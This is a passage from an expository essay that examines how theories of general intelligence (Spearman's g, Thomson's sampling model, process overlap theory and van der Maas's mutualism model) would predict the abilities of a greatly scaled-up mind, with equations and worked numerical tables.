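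Specific limits of this kind do exist. Women with Turner's syndrome, who have one X chromosome instead of two, have a normal spread of IQs on batteries without spatial tests. Yet Jensen reports that they typically do very badly on spatial tests, even when their verbal IQ is above 130. Some people with intellectual disabilities have absolute pitch, the ability to name a note without hearing another, while some of the world's greatest musicians don't. Jensen thought processing speed alone could not explain this. He suspected that the brain's structural features, such as its circuits and specialised modules, matter more for narrower abilities than for *g*. If so, a mind made only faster or more efficient would keep its structural gaps.

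### How far could the candidate causes grow?

Jensen's preferred candidate for the common cause was the speed and efficiency of neural processing. People who react faster on very simple tasks, such as pressing a button when a light comes on, tend to score higher on untimed reasoning and vocabulary tests. Working memory holds a small amount of information for a few seconds while the mind uses it, and Jensen argued that a faster mind gets more done before that information is lost.

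Lehrl and Fischer, at Erlangen in Germany, turned the idea into a formula in which capacity in bits equals speed in bits per second times the number of seconds the information lasts. A mind that takes in 15 bits per second and keeps them for 5 seconds has a capacity of 75 bits. Doubling its speed doubles its capacity, and the formula sets no upper limit. Their measure of capacity correlated with vocabulary at 0.67 in a sample of 672 people and at 0.88 in a much smaller sample. A British team found the same pattern among students, with smaller correlations on individual tests.

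The speed of neurons is limited, however. Nerve fibres conduct faster if they are thicker or have more myelin, the fatty sheath that insulates them, but both take up room. Even the fastest fibres carry signals at only about 100 metres per second. Increasing brain size, another of Jensen's correlates, slows communication across the brain. A brain twice as long, wide and high has eight times the volume, but signals travel twice as far across it and take twice as long unless the fibres also become faster. A mind not made of neurons would escape these limits, but its connections would still get longer as it grew.

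Gains in efficiency may reach a limit sooner than gains in speed. Jensen reports that people high and low in *g* differ only slightly in their fastest reactions but greatly in their slowest, so much of the advantage of high *g* seems to lie in consistency. He compared inconsistency to static on a telephone line, which forces callers to repeat themselves. Once the static is gone, the line can't get any clearer. If someone's reactions average 300 milliseconds and the fastest take 250, reacting at the fastest speed every time would save only a sixth of the time.

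Jensen's most specific proposal, which he held by 2011, was that intelligence is the frequency of the brain's electrical oscillations. Curry reports that brain imaging has not supported it. A better-supported theory, which Rex Jung and Richard Haier were defending by 2007, attributes performance on IQ tests to a network that links frontal and parietal regions of the brain and works more efficiently in some people than in others. Jung and Haier do not claim to know what makes the network efficient, and without knowing that, nobody can say how much more efficient it could become.

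Curry considers working memory capacity the most promising candidate. It correlates at 0.6 to 0.8 with fluid *g*, the factor behind tests of reasoning that need little knowledge, but at only 0.3 to 0.6 with *g* as a whole. It also correlates more strongly with verbal than with spatial tests. Some of the researchers who discovered the link to fluid *g* now think that something else causes both. Even if the correlation with *g* were entirely due to the effect of working memory, a correlation of 0.45 would mean that raising working memory by 10 SD raised G by 4.5 SD and each ability by 3.2 SD. Jensen also describes a tradeoff within working memory, because moving information into long-term memory uses capacity that could otherwise process new information.

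Curry has a further objection to equating *g* with any such mechanism. Psychologists can measure one person's working memory on a scale with a true zero, so it makes sense to talk of doubling it. *g*, like IQ, only ranks people, so even if a mechanism doubled, no one would know how many SDs of *g* that corresponded to.

### Combining every favourable gene

The physicist Stephen Hsu makes the most ambitious extrapolation of *g*, and he avoids the question of mechanism by counting genes. In *On the genetic architecture of intelligence and other quantitative traits*, Hsu (2014) argues that a person who combined gene variants already present in the human population could be far more intelligent than anyone who has ever lived.

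No known variant shifted IQ by as much as one point, so thousands of variants must contribute to the differences between people. Hsu estimates that there are about 10,000. The number of favourable variants a person carries varies roughly like the number of heads in 10,000 coin tosses. Hsu puts one SD of ability at √10,000, or 100 extra favourable variants. He guesses that the mathematician John von Neumann was 6 SD above average, which would mean he had about 600 more favourable variants than the average person. Someone with the favourable version of all 10,000 would be about 100 SD above average. In Nautilus' *Super-Intelligent Humans Are Coming*, Hsu equates this with an IQ of more than 1,000, "if the scale were to continue to have meaning".

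The 100 SD figure does not account for how rare the variants are. In Hsu's more detailed example, each unfavourable version has a frequency of 10 percent, so an average person carries about 1,000 of them and someone with 900 is 3 SD above average. Removing all 1,000 would add about 30 SD, for an IQ of about 550. In the running example, 30 SD of G would raise each ability by 21 SD, which is still far beyond any human.

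The estimate of 10,000 variants is also uncertain. Hsu compared the genomes of several thousand people and found about 40 extra genetic differences for each SD of difference in ability. The method's noise was 50 to 100 differences, larger than the signal, so he treats 10,000 as a rough upper bound. With a quarter as many variants, the possible gain would halve.

The argument also requires the effects of the variants to add up. Hsu gives several reasons to think they do. Relatives resemble each other in IQ roughly in proportion to the genes they share, and breeders can predict the milk yield of cattle by adding up the effects of single variants. His most interesting reason is that unfavourable variants tend to be rare, so any particular pair of them seldom occurs in the same person. Interactions between variants therefore add little to the differences between people, even when the biology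 involves many of them.

That explains why human differences look additive, but it weakens the extrapolation. If living people's scores would look additive either way, they are poor evidence that effects would keep adding up in someone with no unfavourable variants. Suppose each removal helped slightly less than the one before, so removing the first 100 variants added 2.85 SD instead of 3. Few studies would detect the difference. If the gain kept shrinking by the same amount with each removal, removing all 1,000 would add 15 SD, half what the additive model predicts.

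Hsu's best reply is that breeders have already gone this far with other traits. In an experiment that began in the 1890s, more than 100 generations of selection have produced maize strains that differ in oil content by 32 times the original standard deviation, and progress continues. This shows that a population can contain enough variation to move a trait far outside its original range. But the breeders could check the result in every generation, and oil content is one simple quantity. Hsu's other example is the chicken, which laid about one egg a month in the wild and now lays almost one a day. A hen needs about a day to form an egg, so breeders have come close to a limit that further selection on the same variants can't easily move.

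In *Superbrains will not come out of a test tube* (Freethought Blogs, 2016), the biologist PZ Myers objects that nobody knows what an IQ of 1,000 would mean, and he mocks the idea of turning each gene up to its maximum like a knob. Hsu concedes the point about IQ. He claims only that such a person would be far more capable than any of the roughly 100 billion people who have ever lived, and he imagines someone with near-perfect recall, very fast calculation and the ability to follow several trains of thought at once.

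Whether one person could have all of those together depends on how the variants affect separate abilities, which an IQ score doesn't show. The variants needn't all act through one cause. In the bottleneck population, a variant that raises verbal capacity also raises the average test score, so a geneticist who collected every score-raising variant would improve G and all four capacities. The abilities could then rise together, although raising G alone would do very little.

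A commenter in MetaFilter's *Super Intelligent Humans are Coming* raises the opposite possibility, that a variant which improves lateral thinking may make a person less attentive to detail. The comment offers no evidence, but such trade-offs would matter. Suppose that every variant adds 2 units to one ability and takes 1 from another, and that three variants favour verbal over spatial ability for every one that does the reverse. Each variant raises the total score, so a geneticist selecting for IQ would keep them all. Every group of four would then add 5 units to verbal ability and take 1 from spatial ability. To predict the decline in spatial ability, the geneticist would have to measure each variant's effect on each ability separately.

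## What follows if tests draw on overlapping sets of processes?

Under the sampling explanation, a mind improves at a test by acquiring more of the elements that the test draws on, and its scores on other tests improve only if those tests use the same elements. There is no general quantity to raise, so the effect of scaling depends on which elements the mind gains and how many there are to gain.

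### Thomson's dice

By 1912 Spearman had a stricter argument for a general factor than the positive correlations alone. If one factor affects every test and all other influences are specific to single tests, the tests can be ordered so that the correlations fall steadily from the top left of the table to the bottom right, and any two columns of correlations are proportional. Spearman called this pattern a hierarchy. He argued that factors shared by only some of the tests would instead produce separate clusters of high correlations.

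Thomson (1916), in *A Hierarchy Without a General Factor*, pointed out that this argument assumes the clusters don't overlap. One factor might serve tests A, B and C and another might serve C, D and E, so that test C uses both. To keep psychology out of the dispute, he showed the effect of overlap with dice. Each die stood for a factor, and a test's score was the total of certain dice. Of the 145 dice used in his ten tests, 109 counted towards one test each, and the other 36 counted towards several tests, at most five.

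Thomson calculated the correlations that this arrangement should produce and set them beside those from a different arrangement, in which 19 dice counted towards all ten tests. The two tables differed by 0.016 on average, and he estimated that it would take more than 1,000 test-takers to tell them apart. He and his students then threw 5,220 dice, enough to give ten scores to each of 36 imaginary boys, and applied Spearman's own criterion to the results. A perfect hierarchy scores 1, and the dice scored 1.04. (The criterion includes a correction for chance that can push it slightly above 1.)

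Spearman objected that the arrangement was contrived. Thomson agreed that it wasn't random, but one such arrangement was enough to show that the criterion could be met without a general factor. He left the existence of general ability "an entirely open question".

According to *A gaggle of g's*, a critical history of the dispute, the theory took its mature form only in 1950 and 1951. By then Thomson had replaced his hand-picked factors with a common pool of bonds, from which tests draw samples of different sizes. The running example, which draws random sets of 500 from a pool of 1,000 elements, follows this later version.

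### Why the correlation equals the overlap

Suppose test 1 uses *n*<sub>1</sub> elements, test 2 uses *n*<sub>2</sub>, and they share *s*. The elements vary independently across people, each with the same variance, *v*.

- The variance of test 1 is *n*<sub>1</sub>*v*, and that of test 2 is *n*<sub>2</sub>*v*.
- Only the shared elements make the two scores vary together, so their covariance is *sv*.
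- The correlation is the covariance divided by the square root of the two variances multiplied together: *sv*/√(*n*<sub>1</sub>*v* × *n*<sub>2</sub>*v*) = *s*/√(*n*<sub>1</sub>*n*<sub>2</sub>).

When both tests use the same number of elements, the expected correlation is the share of elements they have in common. In the running example it is 250/500, or 0.5. Two of Thomson's tests used 20 and 21 dice and shared five, so their correlation should be 5/√(20 × 21), or 0.24.

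Because *v* cancels out, the correlation doesn't depend on how common the elements are among people. It doesn't depend on the size of the pool either. If there were 10 million elements and each test used a random half of them, the correlation would still be 0.5. Human test scores can therefore show how much two tests overlap, but not how many elements a mind could acquire.

Van der Maas and colleagues conclude from this explanation that the positive manifold is essentially a measurement artefact, because the correlations would disappear if psychologists could build tests that each measured only the intended ability. Kovacs and Conway (2016), in *Process Overlap Theory*, think the overlap is more than an artefact. Test developers already try hard to measure a single ability with each test, and the tests still overlap, which suggests that the overlap comes from how people do the tasks. Work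 outside the testing room presumably mixes processes at least as much.

### The revival of the theory

Psychologists mostly preferred Spearman's account until Bartholomew, Deary and Lawn (2009) revived Thomson's in *A New Lease of Life for Thomson's Bonds Model of Intelligence*. They found that Thomson's model could fit the existing data as well as Spearman's, and they extended it to produce several factors instead of one. Jensen and the psychologist Hans Eysenck had objected to the sampling explanation because some very narrow tests load highly on *g*.

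In the revived model, a person's mental capacity is the total number of elements they have. A follow-up, *Measuring mental capacity* (2013), describes how to estimate this total from test scores and calls it the "power" of the brain. It also corrects a mistake it attributes to Spearman, who apparently thought the model required everyone to have the same number of elements. If everyone did, the positive manifold would disappear from the running example, where two tests don't correlate among people with the same total.

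The weakness of the sampling model is that nobody has said what its elements are, as *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence* (Conway, Kovacs and colleagues, 2021) points out. Until someone does, an engineer or a teacher can't use the model to decide what to add to a mind.

### Filling the pool

An average person in the running example holds half of the elements and scores 250 on each test, with an SD of 11.2. The next table shows how many SDs each ability gains when this person acquires every missing element of one kind.

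| Elements filled in | Verbal | Spatial | Numerical and memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 | +22.4 | +22.4 | +22.4 |
| The 500 that verbal ability uses | +22.4 | +11.2 | +11.2 |
| The 250 that verbal uses and spatial doesn't | +11.2 | 0 | +5.6 |
| The 62 or so that only verbal uses | +2.8 | 0 | 0 |

A mind that holds all 1,000 elements scores 500 out of 500 on every test. It is far beyond any human on all four abilities, and it cannot score higher on these tests.

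If a mind acquires all the verbal elements it lacks and no others, its verbal ability rises by 22.4 SD and each of its other abilities by 11.2 SD, which is the verbal gain multiplied by the correlation of 0.5. The correlation across people predicts the effect of changing one mind in this way for tests of any size, provided that the elements the mind acquires are a fair sample of those the test uses. Otherwise the prediction fails. For example, someone who acquired only the verbal elements that spatial ability doesn't use would gain 11.2 SD in verbal ability and nothing in spatial ability.

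In this model, it is difficult to improve one ability without changing any of the others. With four tests, only about 62 of the 500 verbal elements belong to verbal ability alone. With ten tests of this kind, only about one would. Real abilities overlap less evenly, so improving one by itself is probably easier.

Acquiring every element in the pool also removes a person's relative strengths. Suppose someone starts 2 SD above average in verbal ability and exactly average in spatial ability. After they acquire a random half of their missing elements, they are 12.2 SD above average in verbal ability and 11.2 SD above in spatial ability. After they acquire all of them, both abilities are 22.4 SD above average. In the common-cause model with equal loadings, the same person would keep the 2 SD verbal lead however far G rose.

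### Where the ceiling is

If people hold each element with probability one half, the highest possible score on a test, in SD above the mean, is the square root of the number of elements the test uses. This ceiling is 7.1 SD for 50 elements, barely above the best of eight billion people. It rises to 22.4 SD for 500 elements and 100 SD for 10,000. Hsu's figure of 100 SD for 10,000 gene variants comes from the same arithmetic.

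The ceiling is lower if the elements are common. If people had 90 percent of them on average, someone with all 500 would be only 7.5 SD above the mean, because the average person would already have 450. The correlation between tests would be 0.5 in all these cases, so it can't be used to estimate the ceiling.

The ceiling exists only because a person either has an element or doesn't. Thomson was inconsistent about this. In the dice paper he denied suggesting that psychological factors add up like dice, but Kovacs and Conway quote him elsewhere assuming elements that add up that way and act on an all-or-none principle. Shalizi's simulation in *g, a Statistical Myth* used elements that vary in strength, like height, and that version sets no limit on an element's strength.

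Suppose a mind gained no new elements, but each of its existing elements added ten points to a score instead of one. An average person would then score 2,500 on every test, 201 SD above the old average. The person who began with a 2 SD lead in verbal over spatial ability would reach 221 SD in verbal and 201 in spatial ability, so the lead would grow to 20 SD. Strengthening existing elements therefore widens the differences between a mind's abilities, whereas acquiring more elements from a fixed pool narrows them.

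### Elements that no human has

A mind that already has every element in the pool could still grow if it acquired elements from outside it. The old tests wouldn't detect the additions, because the mind would already have full scores, so researchers would need harder tasks that also require the new elements.

In the next table, a mind that already holds all 1,000 elements gains 1,000 new ones. Each new element adds one point to every ability that uses it. The figures are distances from the human average in the original SDs.

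| Use of the 1,000 new elements | Verbal | Each other ability |
|---|---|---|
| Each ability uses a random half | 67 | 67 |
| 500 spread like this, 500 for verbal only | 89 | 45 |
| All for verbal only | 112 | 22 |

The abilities grow together when the additions are broad and diverge when they are selective. No ability falls in any row, because adding an element for one test does not remove any from another. The neglected abilities in the last row stay at 22 SD, which they reached by filling the old pool, and the new elements would not raise them further.

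The human correlations don't show which row to expect, because they describe how tests overlap within the old pool. If a population of minds also differed in the new elements, with each new element present in half of the minds, the additions in the last row would change the correlations. Verbal ability would use 1,500 elements and spatial ability 500, with the same 250 in common, so their correlation would fall from 0.50 to 0.29. Similarly, if one treats an AI model's training data as the source of its elements, its gains from more data would depend on how many abilities use what the data supply.

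Raising G changes a mind's abilities only in fixed proportions, but someone who can choose which elements to change can alter abilities in almost any combination. In *The Thomson Ability-Sampling Model* (2010), a page of research notes, Shalizi wonders whether a related difference could separate the two theories. With one factor, people's expected scores on several tests must lie along a single line, with only noise scattering their actual scores around it, whereas with thousands of elements the expected scores can lie off the line. He has not tested this idea.

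### When elements compete for room

A tradeoff appears if a mind can hold only a limited number of elements. Suppose the limit is 500, and a mind fills it with the elements of verbal ability. Verbal ability rises by 22.4 SD as before. Spatial ability uses 250 of those elements, so its score is 250, which is average. Without the limit, spatial ability would have risen by 11.2 SD.

Competition reduces abilities less when they correlate strongly, because they use mostly the same elements. If the two tests shared only 150 elements, for a correlation of 0.3, spatial ability would fall to 8.9 SD below average. If they shared 350, for a correlation of 0.7, it would rise to 8.9 SD above average.

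Thomson's model contains no such limit. If humans have one, it must differ between people, or most people must be well short of it, because the example's tests would be uncorrelated if everyone had reached the same limit. Either is plausible. A larger mind might have a higher limit, but the limit might not grow as fast as the number of elements the mind could use.

### When one strength can't make up for another weakness

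In Thomson's model, any element a test uses can make up for the lack of another, so a person with few spatial elements can reach the same score on a spatial test by having plenty of the others. Kovacs and Conway disagree, and their process overlap theory replaces Thomson's unspecified elements with processes that psychologists have studied.

Some of these processes belong to one domain, such as verbal or spatial processing. Others, which Kovacs and Conway call executive processes, keep a goal in mind, ignore distractions and suppress the obvious answer when it is wrong. They give the example of the series 2, 4, 8, where the choices for the next number are 9, 12, 14 and 20. Most people think of 16 at once, and have to discard it before they can find a rule that gives 14. The same kind of effort helps with puzzles made of shapes or words, so most tests draw on executive processes, while only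 a few draw on spatial ones.

Much of the evidence comes from research on working memory. In a simple test, people repeat a list of words or digits. In a more demanding one, they read sentences aloud and remember the last word of each. Scores on verbal and spatial versions of the demanding tests correlate far more strongly than scores on verbal and spatial versions of the simple ones, and Kovacs and Conway attribute this to the extra executive processing the demanding tests require.

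There are several executive processes, and Conway and colleagues stress that no single one enters every item of every test. Executive processes are therefore not a common cause, and the general factor is only an index of how much the processes that different tests draw on overlap.

The theory gives the probability that person *p* answers item *i* correctly:

*P* = ∏<sub>*l* = 1…*D*</sub> e<sup>*S*<sub>*l*</sub></sup> / (1 + e<sup>*S*<sub>*l*</sub></sup>), where *S*<sub>*l*</sub> = Σ<sub>*m* = 1…*C*</sub> *a*<sub>*il*</sub>(*θ*<sub>*plm*</sub> − *b*<sub>*il*</sub>)

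- *D* is the number of domains the item uses, and *C* is the number of processes it uses in a given domain.
- *θ*<sub>*plm*</sub> is the person's level on process *m* of domain *l*.
- *b*<sub>*il*</sub> is how difficult the item is in that domain.
- *a*<sub>*il*</sub> is how sharply the item separates people who are above that difficulty from people who are below it.

Within a domain, the processes add up, so a strong one can make up for a weak one. The formula then multiplies the separate probabilities of success in each domain, because a person has to succeed in all of them to solve the item.

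Suppose a spatial item uses one executive and one spatial process, with *a* = 1. A person whose level on each process matches its difficulty has a 50 percent chance of succeeding on each, and so a 25 percent chance of a correct answer. If their executive process improves by 10 units, the chance of a correct answer rises to about 50 percent, and further executive improvement barely changes it. If the two processes were added together across domains, the same improvement would make a correct answer almost certain.

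### Raising the executive processes

One way to describe a person's ability in this theory is by the difficulty of an item that they get right half the time, if the item is equally difficult in both domains. The next table gives that difficulty for one mind whose verbal, numerical, spatial and memory processes are at 2, 1, 0 and −1, when only its executive level changes.

| Executive level | Verbal (2) | Numerical (1) | Spatial (0) | Memory (−1) | Gap, verbal to memory |
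|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | −2.0 | −2.1 | −2.2 | −2.5 | 0.4 |
| 0 | −0.2 | −0.5 | −0.9 | −1.5 | 1.3 |
| 2 | 1.1 | 0.5 | −0.2 | −1.1 | 2.2 |
| 10 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 | −1.0 | 3.0 |

As the executive level rises, all the abilities at first rise nearly together, then each levels off at the level of its own specific process. The gap between verbal ability and memory grows from 0.4 to 3.0, the full difference between their specific processes. From an executive level of 0, even unlimited executive improvement raises spatial ability by only 0.9. Raising both the executive and spatial processes to 10 would raise spatial ability by 10.

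This resembles the bottleneck version of the common-cause model, where abilities stopped at their own capacities once G was high enough. But G was one quantity, whereas the executive level sums several processes, so the formula lets someone reach a high executive level by improving any one of them enormously. That is hard to believe, and Kovacs and Conway also state a stricter requirement in their text, that each process must work at an adequate level for a correct answer. If they are right about this requirement, executive improvement would have to be broad too.

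Like Detterman's theory, process overlap theory implies weaker correlations among abler people, who fail mainly where their specific processes are weak.

John Duncan and his colleagues found a task on which executive processes seem to stop limiting performance well within the human range. People watched two streams of letters and digits, read the letters aloud from one stream, and had to switch streams when a certain sign appeared. Some people ignored the sign, although they could repeat the instruction correctly before and after the test. This happened to almost everyone who scored more than 1 SD below average on a reasoning test, and to hardly anyone who scored above average. Better executive processes would therefore do little for the upper half of the population on this task, but they may still help on harder tasks, where keeping track of more rules takes more working memory.

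A process can also be essential without affecting the correlations at all. Kovacs and Conway describe a puzzle with coloured triangles that nobody can solve reliably without telling the colours apart. Among people with normal colour vision, differences in colour discrimination would barely affect the scores. Completely colour-blind people would have only a one in three chance of answering correctly, even if they had worked out the rest.

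Suppose everyone has a colour-vision level of 5 in the formula. Colour vision then causes fewer than one failure in a hundred on items of average difficulty (0), so a psychologist studying people could easily overlook it. A mind with the same colour vision but executive and spatial levels of 20 would still fail most items with a difficulty above 5.

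## What follows if abilities help one another grow?

In the mutualism explanation, a mind improves when the limit on one of its abilities rises, or when its abilities help one another more strongly. In the running example, a higher limit on one ability raises the others by about a quarter as much. Stronger help raises all four abilities together, and past a certain strength the equation sets no upper limit on them. Ecologists, who used the equation first, regard the missing limit as a fault in it.

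### The growth equation

Van der Maas and colleagues describe the growth of each ability with

d*x*<sub>i</sub>/d*t* = *a*<sub>i</sub>*x*<sub>i</sub>(1 − *x*<sub>i</sub>/*K*<sub>i</sub>) + *a*<sub>i</sub> Σ<sub>j≠i</sub> *M*<sub>ij</sub>*x*<sub>j</sub>*x*<sub>i</sub>/*K*<sub>i</sub>

- *x*<sub>i</sub> is the current level of ability *i*, and d*x*<sub>i</sub>/d*t* is how fast it is growing.
- *a*<sub>i</sub> is its growth rate.
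- *K*<sub>i</sub> is its limiting capacity, which van der Maas and colleagues think of mainly as a biological constraint, such as the speed of neurons or the size of the neural system behind the ability.
- *M*<sub>ij</sub> is the coupling from ability *j* to ability *i*.

The first term is logistic growth, which produces an S-shaped curve. An ability far below its capacity grows in proportion to its own level. At half its capacity, the term in brackets halves that rate, and at full capacity growth stops. The second term adds help from the other abilities, each of which contributes in proportion to its own level and its coupling.

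Suppose verbal ability is 3, its capacity is 6 and its growth rate is 1. On its own it would grow at 3 × (1 − 3/6) = 1.5. If the other three abilities are each 4 and help it grow with a coupling of 0.16, they add 0.16 × 12 × 3/6 = 0.96 to that speed.

Growth ends when the two terms add up to zero. Multiplying their sum by *K*<sub>i</sub>/(*a*<sub>i</sub>*x*<sub>i</sub>) leaves

*x*<sub>i</sub> = *K*<sub>i</sub> + Σ<sub>j≠i</sub> *M*<sub>ij</sub>*x*<sub>j</sub>

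which is the rule the running example has used so far. For all the abilities at once it becomes *K* = (*I* − *M*)*x*, where *M* is the table of couplings and *I* is the identity matrix (ones on the diagonal, zeros elsewhere). The final levels are therefore *x* = (*I* − *M*)<sup>−1</sup>*K*.

The growth rate and starting level don't appear in that solution, so a fast learner ends at the same level as a slow one with the same capacities and couplings, only sooner. If a burst of tutoring pushes verbal ability above its final level, the gain fades afterwards unless the tutoring also changed a capacity or a coupling. In this model, scaling a mind therefore means changing *K* or *M*.

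### Raising the capacities

In the running example, each ability depends on its own capacity with a weight of 1.127 and on each of the other three capacities with a weight of 0.265, so raising all four capacities by 1 raises every ability by 1.127 + 3 × 0.265, or 1.92.

To see what larger changes do, we also need an average level for the capacities, which the correlations don't supply. Suppose they average 6 with an SD of 1, the same ratio van der Maas and colleagues used in their simulations. Each ability then averages 11.5 across people, with an SD of 1.22. The next table takes a mind that is 2 SD above average in verbal ability and average in the other three, and gives its distance from the human average in SD.

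| Change to the mind | Verbal | Spatial | Verbal lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Verbal capacity + 10 | 11.3 | 2.2 | 9.1 |
| Every capacity + 10 | 17.8 | 15.8 | 2 |
| Every capacity × 10 | 105 | 85 | 20 |
| Coupling doubled to 0.32 | 122 | 120 | 1.8 |

In the second row the abilities diverge, although each helps all the others. Verbal ability gains 9.3 SD and spatial ability gains 2.2, a ratio of 0.24. Someone relying on the correlation of 0.5 would have expected a spatial gain of 4.6 SD.

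The correlation between verbal and spatial ability overstates how much raising a person's verbal capacity would raise their spatial ability. The correlation also arises because spatial capacity contributes to verbal ability, and numerical and memory capacity contribute to both.

### Raising the coupling

The last row of the table comes from help that feeds back on itself. Suppose every capacity rises by 1. Each ability first rises by 1, and then by a further 0.48, because three others have each risen by 1 and pass on 0.16 of it. That second gain produces a third of 0.48 × 0.48 = 0.23, and so on. The rounds add up to

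1 + 0.48 + 0.48² + 0.48³ + … = 1/(1 − 0.48) = 1.92

With the coupling at 0.32, each round is 96 percent as large as the one before instead of 48 percent, and the rounds add up to 1/(1 − 0.96) = 25 times the capacity. In an average mind whose capacities are all 6, each ability would rise from 11.5 to 150 without any change to those capacities.

The multiplier becomes very sensitive to the coupling as the rounds approach full strength. Using the more exact coupling of 0.1604 changes the multiplier only from 1.92 to 1.93, but when the coupling is doubled, the same correction changes it from 25 to 26.

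Raising the coupling also narrows the gaps slightly. With equal couplings, the difference between two abilities equals the difference between their capacities, divided by 1 plus the coupling, so the verbal lead shrinks from 2 SD to 1.8 while both abilities rise by about 120. This is the closest any of the three explanations comes to equal joint growth.

Feedback occurs only when abilities affect one another in a loop. If memory helped the other three abilities but received no help from them, a stronger coupling would raise those three in proportion, with no further rounds of growth.

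### The runaway

If the coupling is above 1/3, each round is larger than the last and the sum grows without limit. Van der Maas and colleagues state that, in general, the abilities settle at a stable level only if every eigenvalue of *M* (which measures how much the matrix stretches certain combinations of abilities) has a size below 1. With four abilities and one coupling *m* between all of them, the largest eigenvalue is 3*m*, so the threshold is 1/3.

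The growth equation shows what happens beyond it. If all four abilities have the same capacity and start at the same level, they stay equal, and the equation reduces to

d*x*/d*t* = *ax*[1 − (1 − 3*m*)*x*/*K*]

It is easier to follow *u* = 1/*x*, which falls as the ability rises and reaches zero when the ability becomes infinite. It obeys

d*u*/d*t* = −*a*[*u* − (1 − 3*m*)/*K*]

so *u* closes in on the value (1 − 3*m*)/*K*, quickly at first and then more slowly. If *m* is below 1/3, this target is positive and the ability levels off at *K*/(1 − 3*m*). If *m* is exactly 1/3, the target is zero, which *u* approaches but never reaches, so the ability grows exponentially for ever. If *m* is above 1/3, the target is negative. On its way there *u* must pass through zero, and the ability becomes infinite at the time

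*T* = (1/*a*) ln[1 + *K*/((3*m* − 1)*x*<sub>0</sub>)]

where *x*<sub>0</sub> is the starting level. The next table gives the level of each ability for a capacity of 6, a starting level of 0.1 and a growth rate of 1.

| Time | Coupling 0.16 | 0.32 | 1/3 | 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.76 |
| 4 | 3.7 | 5.3 | 5.5 | 6.6 |
| 5 | 6.5 | 13.5 | 14.8 | 29 |
| 5.7 | 8.3 | 25 | 30 | 4,200 |
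| 10 | 11.5 | 140 | 2,200 | none |

At a coupling of 0.4 the abilities become infinite at time 5.71, and the equation has no solution after that. At time 2 the four minds have nearly the same abilities, so early growth barely indicates which one will have runaway growth.

Unequal capacities don't prevent runaway growth. Above the threshold, the weakest ability receives help from three others at least as high as it is, which is enough to cancel its self-limitation. It therefore keeps accelerating and can't slow the rest.

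### How far below the threshold are people?

With four abilities, the coupling would have to more than double before human abilities grew without limit. But the choice of four was arbitrary, and the margin shrinks as more abilities are included. In every row of the next table, the correlation between adults' abilities is 0.5.

| Number of abilities | Coupling needed | Threshold | Multiplier | Rise in coupling that reaches the threshold |
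|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.160 | 0.333 | 1.9 | 108% |
| 16 | 0.050 | 0.067 | 3.9 | 34% |
| 100 | 0.0091 | 0.0101 | 10 | 11% |

If the mind had 100 abilities linked in this way, someone whose couplings were 10 percent stronger than average would have a multiplier of 96 instead of 10. Couplings probably do vary between people, as van der Maas and colleagues accepted in 2017, yet no known person is ten times above everyone else. So either the couplings vary very little, or fewer pairs of abilities are linked than assumed here, or the equation already fails within the human range.

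One of the original simulations uses a coupling close to the point where growth becomes unbounded. With 16 abilities, van der Maas and colleagues raised the coupling from 0.05 to 0.065 to produce a general factor that forms early in childhood and then stays stable, which they considered the safest reading of the evidence. At 0.065 the multiplier is 40, and adults' abilities would correlate at 0.99, higher than the correlations in any test battery.

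Few studies have estimated the coupling directly. *Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning Supports Cognitive Development* reports small positive effects in both directions among young people. *Dynamic mutualism versus g factor theory* (2013), which compared people of different ages, did not confirm mutualism.

### Why ecologists reject the runaway

Van der Maas and colleagues took their equation from ecology, where *x* is the population of a species, *K* is the population its environment can support and *M* is the effect of one species on another. When *M* is negative, the equation is a standard model of competition. Positive values describe species that benefit each other, such as a plant and its pollinator, but also produce the runaway growth. Georgescu, Zhang and Maxin (2016), in *The Global Stability of Coexisting Equilibria for Three Models of Mutualism*, quote the ecologist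 Robert May, who called these solutions "silly" because both populations grow without bound "in an orgy of mutual benefaction".

An equation that predicts an infinite population must have left something out, such as food or space, because no population has ever become infinite. Van der Maas and colleagues likewise call unbounded growth unrealistic and advise keeping the couplings small in simulations. They also cite a proof that tiny random disturbances from the environment are enough to prevent such growth.

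Ecologists have repaired the equation in several ways, and each repair changes the forecast for a scaled mind.

**Stronger self-limitation.** Georgescu and colleagues prove that unbounded growth disappears when the self-limiting term rises more steeply than in the logistic equation. In the running example, replacing *x*/*K* with its square in the first term gives a final level of

*x*/*K* = [3*m* + √(9*m*² + 4)]/2

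which is finite for every coupling. To produce a correlation of 0.5, this version needs a coupling of about 1.65, and the abilities settle at 5.1 times their capacities. Doubling the coupling takes them to 10 times their capacities. The original equation matched the same correlation, but there a doubling multiplied every ability by 13.

Georgescu and colleagues also discuss a variant in which one species raises the other's capacity instead of adding to its growth directly. The equilibrium is the same, so adults' scores would be identical, but growth above the threshold is only exponential. At a coupling of 0.4, the abilities would eventually double every 4.2 units of time and never reach infinity. The date of the explosion in the original equation therefore depends on how the abilities help each other grow, which no test of adults could reveal.

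The benefit one ability gets from another may level off. A reader who already knows every word in a book gains nothing more from a larger vocabulary when reading it. Models with this kind of leveling off are common. *An ecological approach to structural flexibility in online communication systems* applies one to social media users and hashtags, which benefit each other up to a point.

Suppose that in the running example an ability stops giving the others extra help once it passes 20, about 7 SD above the human average. Nobody alive is that able, so the correlations between people stay the same. If one mind's verbal capacity rises by 100, its verbal ability gains 93 SD and each other ability gains 22 SD in the original version. With saturation, those gains are 83 SD and 1.6 SD. Even a coupling of 0.4 would bring an average mind only to 30, or 15 SD above average.

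The third repair most weakens the idea that abilities linked in humans stay linked in a greater mind, because the links would hold throughout the human range and disappear just beyond it.

Cropp and Norbury (2019) propose a more thorough repair that writes the resources into the equations. For species that can't survive without each other, the textbook model predicts either extinction or infinite populations, and they show that including resources gives a sensible outcome.

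The growth below the limit may still be real. Neutrons in a chain reaction also multiply exponentially on paper, and although the reaction stops when the uranium flies apart, the explosion has happened by then. Strong coupling between abilities might likewise carry a mind far past any human before something else ran out. The equation gives no estimate of how far, because it doesn't include whatever would run out.

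### Abilities that hinder one another

The couplings don't all have to be positive. Van der Maas and colleagues give the example of chess, which takes so much time to master that an expert may have none left for another speciality. In one set of simulations they drew the couplings at random with an average of 0.05, so that up to about a fifth of them were negative. The correlations varied more, but the positive manifold remained.

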